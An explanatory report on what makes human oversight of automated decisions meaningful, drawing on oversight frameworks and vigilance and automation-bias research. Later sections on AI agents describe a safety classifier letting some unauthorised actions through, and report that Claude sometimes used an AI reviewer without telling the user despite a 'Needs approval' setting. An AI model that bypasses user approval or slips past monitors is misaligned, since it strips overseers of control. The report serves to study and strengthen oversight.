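# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions, and how to tell whether a reviewer paid attention

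## Human oversight of automated decisions and when it counts as meaningful

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by people who can change what the system does or undo its effects. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and armed forces use such systems to score, rank, flag and recommend, and many have a person approve or override the result near the end of the process. Lawmakers increasingly require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while the systems are in use. Psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what a person must be able to do for oversight to count as "effective" or "meaningful", two words that many of them use interchangeably.

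In a hypothetical benefits agency, a model checks the records every month and recommends stopping 10,000 payments because it estimates that the recipients no longer qualify. Five officers must approve or override every recommendation. Each works 20 days a month, so each has 100 cases a day. With six hours a day for reviewing, an officer has 3.6 minutes per case.

The sequence from the data feeds through the model's recommendation to the officer's click and the stopped payment is a *pipeline*, a series of mostly automated steps that turns data about a case into a decision. The officer is the *reviewer*, the person whose task is to check the system's output and approve, change or reject it. When she rejects a recommendation and lets the payments continue, she *overrides* the model. Suppose one of the 10,000 recipients is a part-time warehouse worker whose employer paid him three months of back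 wages at once. The model treated the lump sum as a rise in his monthly income. He still qualifies, and a payslip in his file shows why.

### In the loop and on the loop

The agency would probably describe its officers as "humans in the loop". A human is usually said to be *in the loop* when no decision takes effect until a person acts, and *on the loop* when decisions proceed unless a person intervenes. Some writers add *out of the loop*, for settings where people lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, uses all three terms.

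The agency could move its officers from in the loop to on the loop without changing what they see on their screens. At present, no payment stops until an officer clicks. If management changed the rule so that payments stopped after five working days unless an officer objected, the officers would still spend 3.6 minutes on each file, but they would be on the loop. The change matters most when nobody is at work. If flu keeps all five officers at home on a Monday, the current rule leaves that day's 500 cases waiting and the payments continue. Under the new rule, if the officers stay away until the five days are up, 500 people lose their payments without anyone having reviewed their files.

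*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the vocabulary of human oversight to three fields. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses serve as training material. Because these jobs differ, a phrase that covers all three gives little information about what the human is doing.

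Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the "in the loop" metaphor for deployed decision systems. They trace it to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's diagrams of remotely supervised machines, in which readings travel from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, forming a loop. A benefits decision doesn't form a loop, since the data come from many places and the outcome does not routinely go back to them. They also point out that keeping a colleague "in the loop" in everyday speech means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. A listener can easily confuse the two senses and assume that someone who is only informed has control.

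In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but redefine them by what would happen to the decision if the person were missing. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role *constitutive* and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role *corrective* and compare it to a switch.

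Older schemes rank systems by how much authority the machine has. On the best-known scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more step, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, from gate to switch. The agency's management made exactly this change. Baum and Laux are right about the causal structure, but the difference may be slight for the warehouse worker, because the same payments are stopped whether an officer approves every suggestion or never vetoes one.

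Corrective roles also differ in their timing:

- A supervisor who watches the day's recommendations and can halt any of them before it takes effect is *synchronous*. A batch that waits overnight for her review still counts, because she can act before the money stops.
- An auditor who reads a sample at the end of the month and has the model retrained is *asynchronous*. His work may protect next month's recipients, but it comes too late for this month's decisions.
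- A policy team that rules beforehand that the model may never recommend stopping a disability payment, and revises the rule as results come in, is *anticipatory*.

### Why a click may oversee nothing

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously, is in a position to do so, and can intervene to reduce the risks substantially. An officer who clicks "approve" 100 times a day is a gate, because no payment stops without her click, but that does not make her an overseer. If she approves everything, she has no influence on which payments stop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review students' conversations with an AI system, adopts the taxonomy and also concludes that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". A review step that staff carry out and record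 without examining the case is called a *nominal review*.

A supervisor on the loop may watch attentively all month and never intervene because nothing goes wrong. She still oversees the system, even though she changes none of its decisions, because she would have stopped a bad one.

If overseers are by definition on the loop, then an officer who reads every file and rejects every bad recommendation is not overseeing when she acts as a gate, however well she does it. This sounds odd, but Baum and Laux answer that one person can hold both roles, and that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The officer oversees the production of recommendations, which runs without her and whose output she corrects, but she is a gate in the process of stopping payments, which requires her. This answer is tolerable, if slightly scholastic. The practical worry is that a person who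 has to keep a process moving is part of it, and has less distance from it than a good check needs.

Baum and Laux raise a related worry about how the officer thinks. They call an arrangement *complementary* if the person could have formed the same judgment without the AI, as when a judge sees a risk score but also weighs the case independently. They call it *hybrid* if the person could not, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an AI-generated overlay. They allow for degrees in between. An officer who works from the documents is more like the judge. If she reads only a summary that the model wrote, she becomes more like the surgeon, and her check relies partly on the model she is checking.

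Their main remedy is to add people at other levels. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish at least three layers of oversight. *Real-time* oversight corrects single outputs, *systemic* oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or the work around it, and *compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the agency, the officers would provide real-time oversight, an analyst who tracks the model's errors from month to month would provide systemic oversight, and a compliance officer would provide the third layer. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

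The three-layer framework grew out of a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on the discussions. The participants defined oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risk sufficiently. One working group described it as the last layer of risk mitigation, which depends heavily on the safeguards before it. The participants also adopted four conditions for human overseers from an earlier paper.

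### Four conditions on the reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk. To reliably avert a risk, a person needs causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to). The paper considers an overseer effective if and only if all four conditions hold. In the warehouse worker's case, he loses his money if any one of them is missing.

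**Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. Suppose the officer opens the file, finds the payslip and clicks "override", but the payment software uses the model's list instead of her entry. Her override was what Sterz and colleagues call a *pseudo-option*, which they distinguish from an option that is merely unattractive. If an override takes her twenty minutes of paperwork, she still has causal power, although the paperwork may well weaken her oversight in other ways.

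**Epistemic access** means the officer has sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow. She lacks it if her screen shows only a name, a score and two buttons, and the payslips are in an archive that takes ten minutes to search. Her override works, but she can't find out within 3.6 minutes that this is a case where she should use it.

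**Self-control** means that the reviewer can choose any of the courses open to her and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Suppose the payslip is on the screen and the override works, but the warehouse worker is case 94 of the day, after 93 sound recommendations. The reviewer looks at the payslip without taking it in and approves. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. On their account, the oversight is then ineffective for reasons that have little to do with the overseer's character.

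**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role. The overseer should aim to reduce risk while giving proper weight to the other interests involved. In the last variant, the officer reads the payslip, understands it and approves anyway, because her manager ranks officers by cases closed and every override requires a written report. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder case, in which overseers who know they must file a report after an override may hold back if they believe they would have no good explanation for it.

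Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so effective oversight requires moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this definition, the officer who closes cases to please her manager is responsible for the warehouse worker's loss. If no normal person could have stayed focused on case 94, the officer who reviewed it is not responsible, at least for that click, and we have to ask whether whoever designed the job is.

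The log is a poor guide to any of this. It reads "approved" in three of the four variants and "overridden" only in the first, where the officer did everything right and the payment stopped anyway.

In practice, the conditions would seldom fail one at a time. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to causal power and epistemic access, and exhaustion as a threat to epistemic access, self-control and intentions, so a reviewer who is both rushed and tired can fall short on all four. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. The same 3.6 minutes might be ample for a file with one payslip and far too short for forty pages of bank statements. Sterz and colleagues concede that their account is abstract and that, in certain cases, establishing which working conditions affect which of the four will take considerable empirical research.

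### Two conditions on the whole system

During the 2010s, campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one. It argues that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may be able to influence the wrong part of the process, or may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

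Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia doesn't respond to reasons, and a mechanism implanted by brainwashing isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "mechanism" beyond the individual mind to everything that produces the decision, including machines, operators and interfaces. This yields two necessary conditions.

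The first is *tracking*: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They spell this out with a pair of conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to the agency, the pair runs roughly as follows:

1. If the recipient still qualified, the pipeline would leave the payment alone.
2. If the recipient no longer qualified, the pipeline would stop it.

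Both must hold across a wide range of circumstances, including new ones, and a high success rate does not show that they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. The agency's model may likewise be right most of the time because most jumps in income come from new jobs. But it detects the jump rather than the new job, so it misjudges the warehouse worker, whose income jumped for another reason.

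The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

With tracing but no tracking, the agency's head of data can find out how the model works and accepts that she answers for it, but the model still confuses back pay with wages, and the officers follow it. The warehouse worker now has somebody to complain to, but he has still lost his payment.

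Without tracing, the programmers know that the model misreads lump sums, but they assume that the officers catch such cases and do not see the outcome as their own responsibility. The officers accept responsibility for the decisions, but they believe that the model has already checked for lump sums. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. The pipeline might still track well for a while if few lump sums come through, but nobody is in a position to notice when it stops doing so.

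The two accounts overlap a good deal. An officer who cannot keep her attention on the files weakens tracking, because the reasons in the file no longer affect the result. An officer without epistemic access cannot satisfy the tracing condition, although someone else might. But the accounts disagree about the role of the five officers. Sterz and colleagues ask whether a given overseer is effective, whereas tracking and tracing are properties of the whole arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control does not require a person close in time and place to the outcome. On their view, software that stops payments only after a registered death, under a team that understands it and is accountable for it, could be under meaningful human control with no officer, while the agency with five officers might not be.

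The accounts also differ about bad aims. Sterz and colleagues include the aim of reducing risk in their definition. The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system should follow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control and still pursue wrong goals. If a minister wants 10,000 payments stopped and uses a model because it is crude, the system may still be under meaningful control. The wrong is then deliberate, and it is easy to identify who is responsible.

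Tracking also reveals a problem that case-by-case review can miss even when every officer is alert. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *proximal* reasons, which bear on a single action, from *distal* ones, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. Its example is an AI secretary that turns down meetings. Each refusal is defensible, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. Similarly, each payment the agency stops could look reasonable on its file, while the month's stopped payments fall heavily on people with irregular wages. An officer who sees 100 cases a day, one after another, is badly placed to spot this pattern, so finding it is a task for the systemic layer.

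Baum and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's objection that if the relevant reasons are reasons for everybody, the fact that a system tracks them does not show who is responsible for it. They reply that the reasons belong to people through their roles. Equal treatment of claimants, for example, would belong to the head of a benefits agency. The reply works where somebody clearly holds such a role, and they accept that it limits the theory to those cases.

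Neither account provides a way to measure meaningful oversight. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and notes that the general system properties needed to put them into practice were still missing. The four conditions are also hard to measure because they rely heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting".

### The same record

An inspector visiting the agency would therefore look for something more tangible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two approaches. The first is a checklist, which asks whether the overseers have been trained and warned about the tendency to trust machines too much, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but the agency could pass it in every variant above in which the override button works. The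 second approach is to test whether the overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. This assesses oversight much more directly, but it costs far more, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

The agency will probably produce its log, which shows a named officer's decision on each of the 10,000 cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that, under organisational pressure, such a record may be weak evidence that anyone could have detected or stopped a harmful course of events. It calls arrangements that keep only the appearance of control "fictional human oversight".

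Suppose that all of the model's recommendations are right one day, and two of the five officers each approve 100 cases at the same steady pace. One reads every file and compares it with the model's reason, while the other reads nothing. Their logs are identical, and both are accurate. The officers would have acted differently if the warehouse worker's file had come up that day, but the logs don't record that, so telling them apart would require other evidence.

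## What it takes for a pipeline to engage a reviewer's attention

The pipeline ran the same way whether an officer read every file or read nothing. The agency could instead build it so that, for instance, the "approve" button works only after the officer types in the recipient's monthly income from the payslip.

Such a step should achieve what this report calls *attention activation*, which is not an established term and means that the pipeline causes a reviewer to examine the evidence in a case. Psychologists use related terms. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that Norman Mackworth, who brought the study of *vigilance* into the laboratory in the 1940s, described it as a readiness to perceive and respond. Others use *engagement* for how actively a person works with the material, or *situation awareness* for perceiving and comprehending what matters in one's surroundings.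 These terms describe a person's state, while attention activation describes what a pipeline does in a particular case. A rested, alert officer may still approve case 94 unread if nothing on her screen requires her to read it.

### Where a review can stop

In the warehouse worker's case, the evidence is a payslip that shows three months of back wages. The officer can get any of these distances towards a decision of her own:

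1. The pipeline displays the case, but she doesn't look. She ticks 20 recommendations on the list screen and approves them together, and the payslip stays in an attachment that she never opens.
2. She looks but doesn't examine the evidence. She opens the attachment, sees that it is a payslip and ticks "documents complete".
3. She examines the evidence but doesn't understand it. She compares the payslip with the model's estimate and finds the same high figure in both. The line with the back wages carries an abbreviation she has never come across.
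4. She understands the evidence but forms no judgment. She knows that the sum is back pay, assumes that the model allowed for it, and never asks herself whether the man still qualifies.
5. She forms a judgment: he qualifies, and the payment should continue.

Even then, the override has to work, which is the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require. The screen's designer can strongly influence whether the officer looks and examines. Whether she understands the abbreviation depends more on her training, and whether she asks herself the question depends partly on how much she trusts the model.

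### Watching for something that seldom happens

In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer moving round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Mackworth published the result in 1948, and psychologists now call the decline the *vigilance decrement*.

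Mackworth found that a telephone call in the middle of the session, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, and a manager who sends the officers a memo about staying alert is relying on that same method. Feedback is also scarce at the agency, since an officer who wrongly approves a recommendation may never hear about it.

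Researchers still disagree about what declines. Since the early 1960s many of them have used signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell targets from everything else (*sensitivity*, written d′) from how much evidence she wants before she reports one (the *criterion*, c). Both follow from the share of targets she reports, H, and the share of non-targets she reports by mistake, F. If z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

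d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers needed stronger evidence to report a signal as a watch went on (a stricter criterion), while their ability to tell signals from noise (d′) held steady. Jane Mackworth and a colleague found in the same year that d′ fell. A third view, also from 1963, is that observers stop attending for stretches of time.

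Lapses are hard to tell from low ability or reluctance to object. Suppose an officer who reads every file rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Her d′, which measures ability, is 2.1, and her c, which measures reluctance to object, is 0.2. After lunch she approves every second file without reading it. She judges the files she reads as well as before, but her overall rates halve to 40% and 5%, so d′ drops to 1.4 and c rises to 0.9. She now appears both less able and more reluctant to object. Klein and Feltmate make the same point in general terms. The distinction matters to an employer because a clearer screen may help someone who can't tell good cases from bad ones, but it won't help with files that nobody opens.

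People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, roughly as an airport screener searches bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. This is partly because people search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects when targets were rare and decided sooner that there was nothing to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a screening game whose players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

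*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many of these misses are hasty responses rather than failures to see, and that people correct them if they get the chance. An officer who approves cases in a fast rhythm may likewise realise a second too late what she has just clicked, and an "undo" button would let her reverse it.

When targets are rare, people can also miss more of them as time passes. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants who had 16 targets in each block of just under two minutes improved with practice, and their miss rate fell from 29% to about 17%. Among those who had two targets per block, it rose from 40% to as much as 76% in the last block, although a percentage from any single block is unreliable with so few targets.

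Reading a benefits file is slower and involves more reasoning than these quick searches of displays, so the numbers can only illustrate what might happen at the agency. If the model is wrong once in 100 recommendations, each officer sees one wrong case a day. If engineers improve it until it is wrong once in 1,000, she sees one every two weeks and will probably be worse at spotting it. The better model is still preferable, even though it makes the officers' review worth much less. With 100 wrong recommendations a month and a miss rate of 30%, 30 people lose money they are entitled to. With ten wrong recommendations, only ten people would lose money even if the officers missed every one.

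### Looking without seeing

Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, where it faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

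*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five radiology studies of this kind, and in some of them the unexpected object was medically relevant, such as a large breast mass. The gorilla was not, so one could say that the 20 radiologists who missed it did their job properly. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this blindness. The radiologists in Drew's study did slightly better than the novices, none of whom noticed the gorilla, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a later paper, reports that expertise can also make the blindness worse.

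People find what they are told to look for. If the agency instructs its officers to check payslips for forgery, an officer may look closely at the warehouse worker's payslip, correctly find it genuine, and never notice that it covers three months. An eye tracker would not reveal this mistake, because it would record several seconds of steady looking at the payslip.

### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this research to people who supervise machines. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. The operator must also take over when the machine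 fails, which requires skills that fade without practice. A better machine gives the operator less practice and leaves only the unusual cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training.

An officer who spent years assessing claims from scratch has probably seen back pay dozens of times. A colleague who joined after the agency introduced the model has only ever approved or overridden its recommendations. She can examine a payslip attentively and still not recognize back pay.

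### What reaches a person at all

The officers see only recommendations to stop a payment. If an employer cuts a woman's hours and she becomes entitled to more money, the model may leave her payment unchanged, and no officer will see her file. However carefully the officers work, they can't help her, because the pipeline's designers didn't route cases like hers to a human.

Routing can also protect attention, but reviewers can't catch the errors it doesn't send them. Suppose a new rule sends the officers only the 500 most doubtful cases a month, and these include 80 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations. Each officer now has five cases a day, at 72 minutes each, and about one in six of the recommendations is wrong instead of one in 100. If the officers miss 16% of the wrong ones, as Wolfe's volunteers did when one image in ten held a tool, they catch 67. Before the rule, they missed 30%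 of 100 and caught 70. The *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers detect, has therefore fallen slightly, even though the officers miss a smaller share of the errors they see. With so much time they might well miss fewer than 16%, but they can't catch more than the 80 they are sent.

A deployed example is Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how one of the program's settings determines which actions are checked. The program can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. The program prompts the user to step in only after three blocks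 in a row or 20 in a session.

The classifier works in two stages, and the second makes alerts rarer but lets more unauthorised actions through. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of the test set's 52 actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. With the second, more deliberate stage added, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of the unauthorised ones, about nine of the 52. Anthropic chose the two-stage version, so in use, actions like those nine would run without alerting anyone.

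*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial systems, found that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, sometimes used an AI reviewer without notifying the user, even when the setting read "Needs approval". In one instance, the AI reviewer approved the creation of an email draft. A user with that setting could reasonably believe that every such action was waiting for her approval.

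### Agents that ask permission for every step

Claude Code is an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a series of actions to reach a goal set by its user. Many agents stop before a risky action and ask for permission. In principle, this puts a human in the loop in the strict sense.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the arrangement wears out the person it relies on. The user wants her task finished, but she must also judge whether each step towards it is safe. To do that, she has to keep in mind the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it is using, and this information arrives faster than she can read it. She also does less of the work herself, so she knows it less well each month. This loss of familiarity is Bainbridge's irony again, except that the operator is now an ordinary user.

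Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary reads smoothly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and the next version produces smoother summaries, which are harder to examine critically. This is plausible, since developers have already seen preference training make chatbots flatter their users, but the paper presents the loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it in agents. The paper's evidence that people's skills decline is also mixed. That evidence includes self-reports by programmers, a brain-activity study of essay writing, and better-established research on automation.

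*Approval fatigue* means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they approve so much. Anthropic's post on auto mode reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Neither figure proves inattention, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved them too.

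To test whether people would refuse a harmful command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

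The decline fits Mackworth's, but the evidence has limits. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default. Still, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could refuse several times as often and still miss about half.

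Some of the fault lies with the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, the format that tells the user least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A user can read that line carefully and still not know what she is agreeing to.

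The same Anthropic users who accept 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Users care how the agent will do their task, and a plan explains this in ordinary language. Rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different approach, so it isn't the same kind of refusal as denying a permission prompt. But the percentages do suggest that these users are still exercising some judgment.

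### Support for the overseer

Mitchell and her co-authors propose six groups of measures:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's; the agent asks what assumption an approval rests on |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; review of finished batches instead of single steps |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking of review times and disagreement; planted errors that show whether the user is still checking |
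| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in noticing one's own fatigue |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
| Role design | Overseers with the right expertise, who don't profit from approval and have no output targets |

Several of these measures follow directly from the older experiments. Breaks worked in Mackworth's experiments, and planted errors make targets less rare. Others have less evidence behind them, and the paper marks a few as new proposals. It also warns that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to get good attention scores without paying attention. Users may also dislike the friction. Tests of these measures have produced results mixed enough to need separate discussion.

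They consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and needs the user to authorise it. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They reply that a tired person doesn't read them closely, and that no screen design makes up for a shift that is too long. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply partly by pointing to the feedback loop, since training that relies on the approvals of people who have stopped checking can't be what makes checking unnecessary. This argument works for AI trained on user approval, but less well for AI trained by methods that don't depend on it.

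### Lost attention or attention better spent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more encouraging account of what users do. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

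The inference is weaker than it sounds. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but once she switches the prompts off, she can stop it midway only by interrupting. Anthropic itself adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The reasons for interrupting are mostly practical. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

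Independent data support part of Anthropic's account. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. These users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in a further 45.7% they objected to what it had done, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. People who object that often are clearly reading something, but mostly they read the result after the agent has acted.

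Reviewing the result afterwards works for harms that are still visible in it. If the agent writes a faulty function, the programmer can find it later and fix it. If the agent reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside server, the finished code may show no trace, and finding out later doesn't undo the leak. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review code and approve an agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the others.

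Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions a day takes two irreversible ones. The experienced users' habit seems a sensible use of limited attention for the other 248, but reviewing the result is too late for those two, and a prompt among hundreds of others is a poor way to get a person to examine them first. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They want permission systems to make it clearer which actions a user can reverse, and they warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only mean that the user is tired.

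Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The few requests that now reach a user mostly concern actions the classifier has already blocked, so they should be far more likely to involve real danger than the old prompts were. Wolfe's results suggest that people will take them more seriously, but Anthropic's test measured only how people handle the old prompts.

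## Automation bias and complacency

Norman Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer without a machine to tell them when it jumped. The officers at the benefits agency get a recommendation with every file, and it is right 99 times out of 100. This gives them a reason to look less closely, and it lets them submit the recommendation as their own answer for files they haven't looked at.

*Complacency* means monitoring a system too little because one assumes it works. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other available information. An officer who no longer opens the payslips is complacent even in a week when every recommendation is right. Her automation bias does damage only when she reaches the warehouse worker's file and stops his payment because the model recommended it.

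Her mistake would be a *commission error*, because she would be following a wrong cue although other available information contradicts it. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the system gave no cue. If officers could see every file and one passed over the woman whose employer had cut her hours, because the model hadn't flagged her, that would be an omission error. Currently, no officer receives her file, so the fault lies with the routing. Both terms apply only when there is a wrong answer, but a system can also steer people between acceptable options.

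Even professionals can follow automated advice that is wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

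### Attention as the common cause

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experiment to show that complacency harms performance. Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some, and the volunteers had to catch those. The system's reliability stayed constant at either 56% or 88% for some volunteers and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught 33% of the missed malfunctions when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied.

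Predictability seems to have been enough to make people relax, and even a system that misses nearly half of the malfunctions can be predictable. An officer whose model is wrong once in 100 files, month after month, is in much the same position as the volunteers whose system had constant reliability. But when the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they monitored them well, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

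In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where a person's attention goes. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people shift their attention to the manual tasks and away from the gauges or documents that would show them the machine's mistakes. How far they shift it depends on their attitude to machines, their workload, and how reliable and consistent the system is. The habit grows because the system is usually right, so skipping a check usually does no harm, and each uneventful shift at work makes the next check seem less necessary. A failure can restore a person's vigilance only if they notice it.

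This account explains omission errors easily, since a person who isn't looking at the gauges can't see what the system missed. Commission errors could happen in three ways. The person may not look at the contrary information, may look at it without taking it in (as Trafton Drew's radiologists did with the gorilla), or may take it in and give it too little weight. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who looked at the information then neglected or underweighted it.

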